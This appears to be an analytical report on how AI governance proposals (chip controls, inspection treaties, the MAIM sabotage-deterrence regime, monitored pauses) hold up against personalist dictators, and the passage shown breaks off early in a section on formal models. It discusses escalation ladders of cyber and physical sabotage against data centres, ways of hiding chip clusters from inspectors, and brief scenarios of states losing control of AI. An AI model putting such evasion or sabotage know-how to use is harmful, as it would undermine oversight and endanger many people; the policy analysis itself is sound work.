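# AI governance proposals that assume rational states, tested against personalist autocracies

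## Personalist rule, rationality and three ways of governing AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on scarce hardware and its effects cross borders, so researchers and officials have proposed several ways for states to restrain one another's AI development. The proposals use quite different methods, but most assume that a state such as China or the United States acts as a single decision-maker that has stable aims and adequate information and responds to incentives. This rational state assumption is often a good enough simplification. It seems weakest in a personalist autocracy, a dictatorship in which one leader controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party or army can reliably restrain or remove him.

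Political scientists have studied personalist rulers mainly through wars, nuclear programmes and economic growth. Nobody appears to have tested the AI governance proposals against them directly, so any lesson for AI is an inference from that research.

### Three proposals

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or limiting access to advanced chips and data centres. Compute is the processing power, mostly from those chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. It is convenient to control because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. A government might ban chip exports to a rival, keep a register of who owns the chips, or require a licence for the largest data centres. The supplying country can do much of this without its rival's consent.

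A verification regime needs that consent. It consists of the declarations, inspections and technical checks that parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others comply. If several states agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, each would want to know that the others weren't secretly running larger ones. Inspectors might visit declared data centres or read usage records stored on the chips. The usual model is nuclear arms control.

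Deterrence by sabotage relies on threats. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Such a bid would probably aim at superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) The deterring state announces a red line, an action that it says will trigger its response. Sabotage combines two ways of dissuading a rival: denial, which makes the forbidden project likely to fail, and punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the project's gains.

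### One leader, a party or a junta

The standard definition of personalist rule comes from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) argued that kinds of authoritarianism differ from each other as much as they differ from democracy. She sorted dictatorships into three types and mixtures of them. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. In a single-party regime, one party dominates access to office and control over policy, even if other parties legally exist. Under personalist rule, access to office and its rewards depends much more on the discretion of one leader. He may be an officer and may have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party makes decisions independently of him.

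Uniforms and party names are poor guides to whether a regime is personalist. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014, *New Data Set*) class a regime as personalist if a general dominates his fellow officers, and as military only if other officers can constrain the leader. Another data set classes any dictator who has ever served in the armed forces as military, which is easier to code but loses this distinction.

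The important practical difference is whether insiders can remove the leader. Soviet party officials removed Nikita Khrushchev. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) describes military juntas as often having term limits and councils of senior officers, both backed by the threat of a coup. Personalist rulers try to prevent their removal by setting up overlapping security forces that spy on one another, reorganising institutions wholesale, and filling high posts with relatives or nobodies. These measures, known as coup-proofing, can weaken the military. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication even between senior officers, which left Iraqi commanders barely able to plan, coordinate units or hold basic training exercises.

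Personal rule is distinct from harsh rule and does not imply a weak state. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) point out in *The Personalist Penalty* that the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were "hard" autocracies with fairly strong institutions, while Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan combines some democratic features with highly concentrated power. Way and Weeks similarly note that Stalin dominated a highly developed bureaucracy. A personalist ruler may thus command a state capable of running a large technical programme.

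### Measuring personal power

To turn the concept into data, Way and Weeks built an index from eight questions, using information that Geddes had collected on authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 1999:

- Does access to high government office depend on the leader's personal favour?
- Do country specialists regard the politburo (the party's top committee) or its equivalent as a rubber stamp for his decisions?
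- Does he personally control the security forces?
- If a party supports the regime, does he pick most of the members of that top committee?
- Does the first leader's successor or heir apparent come from the same family, clan, tribe or ethnic minority?
- Has the leader badly disrupted the normal military hierarchy, or created new forces loyal to him personally?
- Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions, tribes, religions or ethnic groups?
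- If he comes from the military, has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions?

On this index Stalin and Mao count as personalist rulers, and Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin do not, although all four led communist parties. Geddes's own typology gives more weight to a regime's overall structure and classifies Stalin and Mao under single-party rule. The index is better suited to an argument about how one man decides. But it has a gap, because for the years after 1999 Way and Weeks had to rely on an updated classification without the underlying answers.

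A yes-or-no label also hides change over time. Song and Wright (2018), in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective*, scored regimes year by year on ten indicators of control over appointments, the party and the military. China's score rises steeply during the Cultural Revolution, then falls as the party reasserts itself in the early 1970s and arrests Mao's wife and her allies after his death. In North Korea, Kim Il-sung took control of the army and then the party, which by 1968 simply approved his decisions. Vietnam had a similar party and revolutionary past, but its score stayed low for most of the period and peaked at the average for all dictatorships.

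Different measures of personalist rule agree rather little. Blattman and colleagues compared six and found pairwise correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, most of them around 0.2, while eight measures of autocracy itself correlate at 0.73 or better. Some of the disagreement is natural, since one measure covers legal limits on the executive and another covers control of soldiers. But the six disagree even about Mao's years in power, and the choice of measure affects results. In their main analysis, slower economic growth under personalist rule is statistically clear on two of the six measures. When a study makes claims about how "personalist regimes" behave, it is worth checking how the researcher identified them.

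### Which states count today

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, counted 23 per cent of all dictatorships as personalist in 1988 and 40 per cent three decades later.

Russia is the least contested example of personalist rule among the cases that matter for AI. CNAS (2021) describes how Vladimir Putin eliminated checks from the legislature, the courts, regional governments and civil society, and put loyalists in key positions. Scholars disagree more about how to label North Korea than about the facts. Several data sets list it as a civilian or one-party regime because a party formally rules, while Geddes and colleagues code it as a hybrid of party and personal rule. Song and Wright find it more consistently personalist than China or Vietnam, and note that the party could not stop Kim Il-sung from preparing his son for the succession from as early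 as 1974. Their data end in 2010, before either Kim Jong Un or Xi Jinping came to power.

China is the hardest case and, for AI, the most important one. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues tried to prevent a repeat of his rule through term limits, a retirement age and regular meetings of party bodies, as *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) recounts. Xi has undone much of this. When China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright judged in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?* that Xi had not yet become a personalist dictator but was getting closer. High office depended on loyalty to him, and he largely controlled appointments to the top party committee and the security apparatus. But he had risen through an existing party in which competence still counted, and he had no armed force loyal to him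 alone, as Putin has in the National Guard.

Seven years later, the same three scholars had hardened their view. In *A New Era of Strongman Rulers Is Upon Us*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2025) call Xi and Donald Trump "unchecked by domestic or institutional constraints". This was a newspaper essay, not a new scoring, but other specialists have moved in the same direction. Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, lists China with Russia and North Korea in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*. A 2026 article in China Leadership Monitor compares Xi's one-man rule to Mao's later years.

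Scholars disagree about how secure Xi is. *China in Xi's "New Era"* appeared before the purges of his third term. Shanaz (2026) describes how those purges, along with economic trouble and talk of elite discontent, have since provoked a debate over the stability of his rule. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, sees no serious challenge and expects Xi to begin a fourth term in 2027. The purges are consistent with either view, because a ruler who can dismiss senior officials at will scores high on personal power, but one who has to keep doing it may not feel safe. On balance, China now seems to belong near the personalist end of the scale, though its ruling party is far older than Xi's leadership and may well outlast him.

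The Gulf monarchies, which have become large buyers of AI chips, fit the scheme badly. Geddes left monarchies out of her original data. The later data set puts them in a separate category, on the grounds that a royal family rather than an individual controls policy and the succession. Knutsen likewise classifies Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as absolute monarchies. Way and Weeks note that a monarchy can resemble either a personalist or a single-party regime, because some ruling families constrain the monarch considerably. Whether a given Gulf ruler is personalist in the sense used here depends on whether his relatives can still stop him, which can't be determined from his country's classification as a monarchy.

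Democracies can become more personalist too. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021) introduced an index of personalism for the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 and found that personalism had risen in recent years. In an interview for ECPS's *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Frantz says Trump has turned the Republican Party into a "personal political vehicle". Knutsen expects further damage to American institutions but thinks elections, a free press and civil society will remain checks. The United States is not a personalist autocracy by the definition above, but some of the problems that follow could still arise there in milder form.

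### Four departures from the rational state

A personalist ruler can violate the rational state assumption in four ways. These often occur together, but they have different causes and would need different remedies.

A personalist ruler's payoffs may differ from his country's. Blattman and colleagues summarise the theory that an unconstrained autocrat bears fewer of the costs of war and may collect more of its benefits. The same reasoning can apply to a forbidden AI project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project would bring the country gains worth 30 and expected penalties worth 50. A state that counted both in full would stop. A ruler who captures a third of the gains and feels a tenth of the penalties compares 10 with 5 and goes ahead. He is acting rationally, and the threat fails because most of the penalties fall on the country rather than on him.

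North Korea offers some support for the idea. Way and Weeks note that Kim Jong Il spent heavily on nuclear weapons in the early 1990s while large numbers of people starved, and argue that foreign condemnation can even help such a ruler, who blames outside enemies for his problems. Domestic politics may not constrain his diplomacy either. Leaders elsewhere face audience costs, the domestic penalty for making a threat or promise and then backing down. Jessica Weeks argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that personalist regimes have no effective domestic audience, which suggests that foreigners have less reason to believe such a ruler's threats and promises.

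A personalist ruler is still vulnerable in some ways, though. Way and Weeks cite research in which sanctions destabilised personalist dictators more than party or military rulers, possibly because personalist dictators need outside income to pay their supporters. Losing power is also more dangerous for them. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of ousted personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent in dominant-party regimes. Such a ruler may care little about damage to the national economy but respond sharply to threats to his hold on office.

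He may also be risk-seeking, meaning he prefers a gamble to a certain outcome of the same expected value, such as a coin toss for 100 or nothing over a sure 50. Weeks argues that personalist systems tend to select leaders whose personal characteristics make them more willing to use force. Way and Weeks also cite psychological profiles that find extreme narcissism in several dictators, though diagnosis from a distance is weak evidence.

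Circumstances can lead a ruler with no taste for risk to behave similarly. A leader gambles for resurrection when he takes a bad bet because he expects to lose office or his life without a dramatic success. If he already expects prison, a failed gamble leaves him little worse off. This is a case of separate payoffs, since the bet is terrible for the country but defensible for him. Observers can rarely tell from a single decision which kind of ruler made it. The distinction matters because an offer of personal safety might calm a frightened ruler but would do much less to calm one who likes risk.

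Bad information is a separate problem. Blattman and colleagues describe the "dictator's dilemma", in which subordinates who fear reprisal censor themselves and the ruler loses facts he needs to survive. Choosing officials for loyalty over competence makes it worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that the heads of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme hid major failures and delays from Saddam. He realised he was not getting the full story, but his state lacked the institutions to audit the programme's heads. A ruler in this position may reason well from false premises. With AI, he might never hear how serious a rival is about its red line, or that his own engineers have lost control of a system.

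Lastly, a personalist ruler's promises bind nobody after him. Geddes observed in 1999 that personalist regimes are especially vulnerable to the death of the leader, and according to Knutsen, the whole regime is more likely than not to collapse when he dies or is removed. The data in Geddes and colleagues also show personalist regimes failing at about the rate at which their leaders are ousted, whereas dominant parties more often survive losing a leader. That comparison leaves out natural deaths, and the Kim family has passed power on twice, so collapse is far from certain. But even where the regime survives, there is no independent party or army to uphold the old ruler's promises.

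This too is compatible with complete rationality. The ruler may sincerely intend to keep an agreement, and keep it for as long as he lives. But if he is already in his seventies, as Xi and Putin are, his partners have to consider whether a twenty-year inspection deal will outlast him.

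## What the AI proposals say they assume about states

Proposals to restrain AI development usually discuss states and seldom the individuals who run them. The proposals still depend on those individuals, because each one works only if someone in a foreign government notices a warning, fears a loss or keeps a promise. The texts state some of these assumptions openly, and others follow from what a proposal requires a government to do.

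### How MAIM is meant to work

The idea of MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument starts with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. The first state to achieve such a recursion might reach superintelligence well before anyone else and develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent.

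Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a leading state's AI project would endanger its rivals whether or not it went well. If the state lost control of its AI, the AI might threaten everyone, and if the state kept control, it could dominate everyone. They conclude that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, and will disable a threatening project rather than wait for the result.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying, then moves to covert interference with the training of AI models, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and finally broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. Defence looks difficult because nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as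 long and would still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. A government considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect to lose the project before completing it, and so should not begin. The decision not to begin depends on the judgement of whoever runs that government.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default but needs to be maintained. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear so that nobody misreads an attack, to build data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give states a reason to adopt better verification.

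### Rational superpowers and rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes its clearest statement about rationality in its advice on keeping MAIM stable: like nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires that "destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors". The surrounding passage suggests that the concern is "rogue regimes or extremist factions" acquiring large numbers of AI chips. The paper proposes stopping chip smuggling so that decisions stay with more responsible states.

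The strategy uses mutual sabotage to restrain superpowers by influencing their intent. Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Because these actors are less predictable, the strategy would limit their capability instead, mainly by keeping chips and powerful models away from them.

A personalist great power with its own chips fits neither group. Its rivals can't rely on stopping smugglers, because it can make at least some of the chips it needs. But its ruler may be as hard to predict as the people to whom the strategy would deny chips altogether. North Korea presumably counts as a small pariah state, but China and Russia do not, despite Russia's weaker AI industry. For these two countries, MAIM relies on influencing intent, but it has no test of whether a particular ruler will respond.

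Hendrycks and colleagues see part of the problem. They warn that competition could push officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They attribute this to rivalry between states, so it could affect any government. They also warn that AI surveillance might make possible an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They treat this as a danger to the world, but it could be the main attraction for a personalist ruler. Given what happens to most such rulers when they lose office, an AI system that made a coup impossible would be very valuable to him, even if it did little for his country. This is an inference from general research on dictators. If it is right, the ruler and the state may differ in what they stand to gain from superintelligence, as well as in what they stand to lose by pursuing it.

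### Seven conditions for deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to superintelligence development, has tested MAIM against older theories of military deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. A rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
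2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its willingness to do so is credible.
6. The threatened harm outweighs the rival's possible gains.
7. The rival is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks MAIM's weakest point is its red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, but by then a rival may be so close to superintelligence that other states would have little time to react. Progress towards automation is also gradual, so a state could get there without any single step that clearly justified an attack. MIRI also sees a circular problem with inspections. MAIM is supposed to give states the leverage to demand them, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat.

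The fourth and sixth conditions face a different difficulty because sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises mentioned in the essay, sabotage slowed American and Chinese AI projects but never stopped them, though the sample was small. Delay seems a weak penalty for a state that might gain world dominance. MIRI thinks states would probably have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation more likely.

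The seventh condition comes closest to assuming that states are rational, but it is fairly modest. It requires the rival to consider costs and benefits when it decides, not to be perfectly rational. MIRI suggests that risk aversion could help MAIM, because a cautious government might give up a project that was likely to fail even if the expected value was in its favour. But MIRI also lists factors that could have the opposite effect, including fear, ambition, domestic pressure, a sense of crisis and "specific leadership psychologies".

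A personalist ruler could meet the seventh condition and still be hard to deter. Because his payoffs may differ from his country's, the sixth condition has to hold for him personally. A threat to the national power grid might satisfy it for the state but not for him.

A ruler's attitude to risk also changes how effective the sabotage has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values the status quo at 40, winning the AI race at 100 and a ruined project at 0. If he is neutral about risk, rivals deter him by reducing his chance of success below 40 per cent. If he is risk-averse and values each outcome at the square root of its number, they only need to reduce it below about 63 per cent. If he is risk-seeking and values each outcome at the square of its number, they must reduce it below 16 per cent. Sabotage that only delays a project may reduce his chance below 63 or even 40 per cent,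 but getting it below 16 per cent would be hard.

Bad information can undermine the third condition, since a red line that is clear to a foreign ministry may not be clear to the ruler. MAIM also expects each side to deter the other, so both sides must make credible threats, which is harder for a ruler who faces no audience costs.

### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, has put rough numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) He breaks MAIM into three premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

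- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these estimates gives roughly 25 per cent. They are one person's judgements, but readers can use them to see where a different kind of ruler would matter.

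Delaney says he treats China and the United States as unified actors that make coherent decisions. He thinks this is "somewhat accurate" for China and less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the important choices. Concentrated power can make a country's decisions more unified, but unified decisions don't necessarily serve the country.

Delaney also says that similar dynamics could apply if the two countries swapped roles, but this seems hasty. One of his main reasons for expecting the United States to back down is that its public would rather avoid nuclear war than gain a decisive advantage, and its government would still be accountable to that public. If China led and the United States threatened sabotage, that reason would mostly no longer apply. Lowering the third figure to 30 per cent, for illustration, would reduce the overall estimate to about 13 per cent.

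Under the roles Delaney assigns, personalist rule could raise the estimate. If such rulers are more willing to use force, as Weeks argues, the second figure might be 80 per cent and the total about 34 per cent. That would mean more sabotage, and probably not a safer world. The effect on the first premise is harder to guess. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might not recognise the danger in advance. If the ruler shared that scepticism, his officials might hesitate to correct him.

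Russia may be a more worrying case than China. Delaney suggests it could have more reason to sabotage others because it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They attribute this to Russia's weak AI programme and don't discuss its ruler, but personalist rule would also make that preference more likely.

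### Seeing the other side, and the reply to the critics

MAIM requires each side to know roughly what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons for doubting that they can:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because better algorithms can partly replace them. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025.
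- A breakthrough may happen faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it.
- Many laboratories at many sites are doing the work.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

As a result, a government might attack a harmless cloud-computing programme or overlook a real bid for dominance. But the critique still assumes rational states, and most of the errors it describes occur before the information reaches a government. In a personalist autocracy, errors can also arise between the intelligence service and the ruler. Officials might exaggerate a foreign threat he already believes in, or play down a foreign lead he could blame them for. Nobody has shown this happening with AI, but it follows naturally from the dictator's dilemma.

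Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks, or may lack, most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is obvious, its source is known and retaliation is close to certain. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, and an attack on a data centre may fail and may also provoke a response. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack.

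MAIM requires leaders who are bold enough to attack a rival's project and cautious enough to abandon their own when threatened. A prudent government might do both, since both would protect its survival. A risk-seeking ruler seems likely to attack a rival's project but not to abandon their own.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous with or without MAIM, and they argue that even rational states will escalate without cooperative measures. They say red lines are workable because, in most projections, an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear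 response, and states seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If verbal warnings fail, minor sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

Their answer on rationality is brief. They find it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence, including rationality, and point out that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even when events strained those assumptions. That is a fair warning against demanding perfect conditions, but it doesn't establish how much strain MAIM could withstand. The nuclear record is a limited guide because, as they stress, MAIM is very different. It disables a project in advance, while nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack.

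This difference helps their case in one respect. If rivals can reliably destroy a ruler's AI project, it doesn't matter whether he is reasonable, because the project will stop anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. But at that point MAIM is closer to prevention by force than to deterrence. It also depends on sabotage doing more than delaying the project and on the ruler not responding with something worse, and its critics doubt both. Hendrycks and Khoja say they don't believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a robust response, but whether a personalist ruler would do so is the point in question.

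Vague red lines are also a particular problem in personalist autocracies, because officials who fear the ruler may choose the interpretation he would like to hear. A public, specific threat would be harder for them to soften, but it might also be harder for the ruler to back down from without embarrassment.

### Controlling chips without the ruler's consent

Compute governance requires much less of a foreign ruler, at least when the supplying country enforces the controls. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a scheme to keep advanced AI chips from rogue actors. A company selling the chips would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Trusted buyers could get exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering.

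The chips could do some of the checking. A chip can time signals from several known places to establish its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could shut down if someone moved it without permission. It might also need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working, or block connections to chips outside an approved list. These features would make smuggled chips less useful.

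None of this requires the target ruler to be well informed, cautious or loyal to his country's interests, because it works by denying him the chips. It does require the suppliers to agree on a policy, enforce it and maintain it. There are few suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of a machine needed to make them. But it adds that China has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

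Supplier controls therefore work best against the states that *Superintelligence Strategy* calls rogue actors, and less well against a great power that can replace the imports. They also can't stop a ruler from using chips he already has. Outsiders can do that only by force or with some cooperation from him. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar division. It recommends that governments track AI hardware, keep the supply chain concentrated and invest in chip monitoring now. On its account, actual international restraint would take at least minimal trust between the major powers.

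### A treaty with registers and inspectors

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted such an agreement in unusual detail. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. They assume that each side will distrust the other and suspect it of hiding chips.

The draft measures AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, and cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present and approve each run in writing, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would have no oversight.

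To enforce the limits, every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. Each country would submit a register of its chips within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from an international technical body. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work would help show what the chips were doing.

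The scheme can tolerate a dishonest ruler up to a point. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents easily and think they could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. For smaller sites the draft relies on domestic authorities, who can demand sales records, interview technicians and send in the police. If 16 chips would take two years to reach the prohibited threshold, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass it in about 12 days. The draft therefore depends on the home government to police some sites that are large enough for cheating to matter.

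Scher and colleagues say that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own effort, so they add intelligence gathering and surprise inspections as further safeguards. Their draft also requires each country to have a domestic agency that penalises forbidden research. In a personalist autocracy, such an agency might control private companies effectively but be unable to investigate a project the ruler had ordered. Whistleblower protections would have the same weakness. Inspectors could interview AI researchers, but officials from the researchers' own country might sit in to prevent misconduct, and in a dictatorship their presence could easily silence the researchers.

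The ruler would also have to want the agreement. Scher and colleagues say neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025, but they believe leaders who understood the danger would act. This assumes a lot about how well informed a ruler is, but the assumption about his interests is more plausible than it might seem. A ruler can leave his people to bear sanctions or a recession, but he can't escape human extinction. If he really believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, his interests are much closer to his country's than in an ordinary arms race. He might still doubt the warning, or think that he personally could control the technology.

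*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It starts from the premise that an agreement's political chances can depend on whether states can check compliance. Better checks reduce the need for trust, but states still need a way to respond when someone cheats. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty lists responses including sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The treaty therefore relies on some of the same threats as MAIM, and on a ruler who responds to them. It also provides for orderly withdrawal, which gives a ruler's successor a legal way to leave an agreement he didn't make.

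### Putting a ruler into Gan's model

The economist Li Gan has worked out when a monitored pause would be worth keeping. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to stop advancing AI for 36 months. In his main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. These are payoffs to countries, and Gan chose them as illustrations. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. The minimum is

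monitoring rate = ln[(cheat − race) ÷ (pause − race)] ÷ response window,

where the rate is the expected number of findings per month if one country cheats, and the window is the time left to respond. With a 12-month window, the minimum is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 12, or about 0.032. Each country would accept up to 0.056, because beyond that the cost of monitoring would exceed its gain of 1.5 from avoiding a race. The agreement is possible at first but gets harder to sustain. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating follower needs less and less time to catch up. In this example cooperation becomes too expensive after 18.9 months.

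At the model's minimum monitoring rate, the other side catches cheating in time in only about 32 per cent of cases. That deters a risk-neutral government because cheating and complying then have the same expected value. But if a ruler decides for himself and is risk-seeking, he would by definition prefer to cheat.

The agreement is even more likely to fail when a ruler's payoffs differ from his country's. Part of the gain from a pause in Gan's example is the money each country saves by not racing. If one ruler bears none of that spending himself and everything else stays the same, his payoffs become 2.7 for a joint pause, 4.0 for successful cheating and 1.8 for a race. The minimum monitoring rate rises to ln(2.2 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 12, or about 0.074, which is more than the other country would pay for. The agreement fails on its first day, although neither country's interests have changed. Gan doesn't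 make this calculation, and the exact numbers mean little, but it suggests that a deal between two states can look sound even when one of the people signing it has no reason to comply.

### Warning instead of limits

A less ambitious agreement might require less of a ruler. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers one that would let the United States and China continue developing AI but require them to declare any very large training run in advance. He presents this as a way to reduce surprise, not to cap capability. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and could request limited access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments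 would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

Daley states his assumptions more explicitly than most. Both states must value warning, expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly. The downsides of an emergency effort to catch up must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If the leading state thinks it can win permanently, he writes, it has no incentive to take part, and verification can't create a shared interest. He also discusses how checking compliance can expose secrets, a problem that formal models of arms control cover in more detail.

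Personalist rule has mixed effects on this bargain. Daley describes how an agreement needs the assent of domestic politicians, security agencies and bureaucracies, which can keep demanding stricter verification until no deal is possible. A ruler who dominates all three can ignore their demands, so he might accept an agreement that a more constrained government couldn't get approved. But the same freedom lets him abandon it later, and laws that bind his country's laboratories may not bind him.

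The value of a warning also depends on who receives it. Daley's secretariat could tell a government that its rival had begun a large training run, or that nothing unusual was happening. If the ruler distrusts foreign inspectors and his security services tell him otherwise, the agreement may do little to calm him.

The table compares the proposals by the four ways a personalist ruler can differ from a rational state. An assumption is "stated" if it appears in the proposal's text and "implied" if the proposal would probably fail without it.

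| Proposal | The ruler shares the country's gains and losses | The ruler isn't risk-seeking | The ruler is well informed | Promises outlast the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Implied: fear for national survival guides him | Implied: he won't bet on surviving sabotage | Stated that readiness to attack must be common knowledge; implied that he hears about it | Implied for inspections; hardly needed for threats |
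| Chip controls by suppliers | Not needed to withhold chips | Not needed | Not needed for the target; stated that suppliers must know where chips are | Implied only where he holds licensed chips |
| Treaty draft (Scher and colleagues) | Implied: he fears extinction more than he wants an advantage | Implied: a small chance of extinction is enough to stop him | Stated: leaders must understand the danger | Implied: successors keep a halt that may last decades |
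| Monitored pause (Gan) | Stated: payoffs belong to countries | Implied: he compares expected payoffs | Stated: findings are truthful and public | Stated: payoffs stay fixed during the pause |
| Advance warning (Daley) | Stated that both states value warning; implied that their rulers do | Implied: he won't gamble on a lasting lead | Implied: warnings reach him intact | Implied: successors keep the law and the secretariat |

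## What formal models predict when the ruler is not the state

Gan's model of a pause, like many others, assigns each country a single set of payoffs. Economists and political scientists have built such models of war and arms control for decades, and some have studied what changes when the ruler has his own payoffs. Most of this work is about armies and territory, so applying it to AI is again an inference.

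### Why rational states fight at all

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight when war is costly for both sides. The two governments could have agreed beforehand on whatever settlement the war produces and saved the lives and money.

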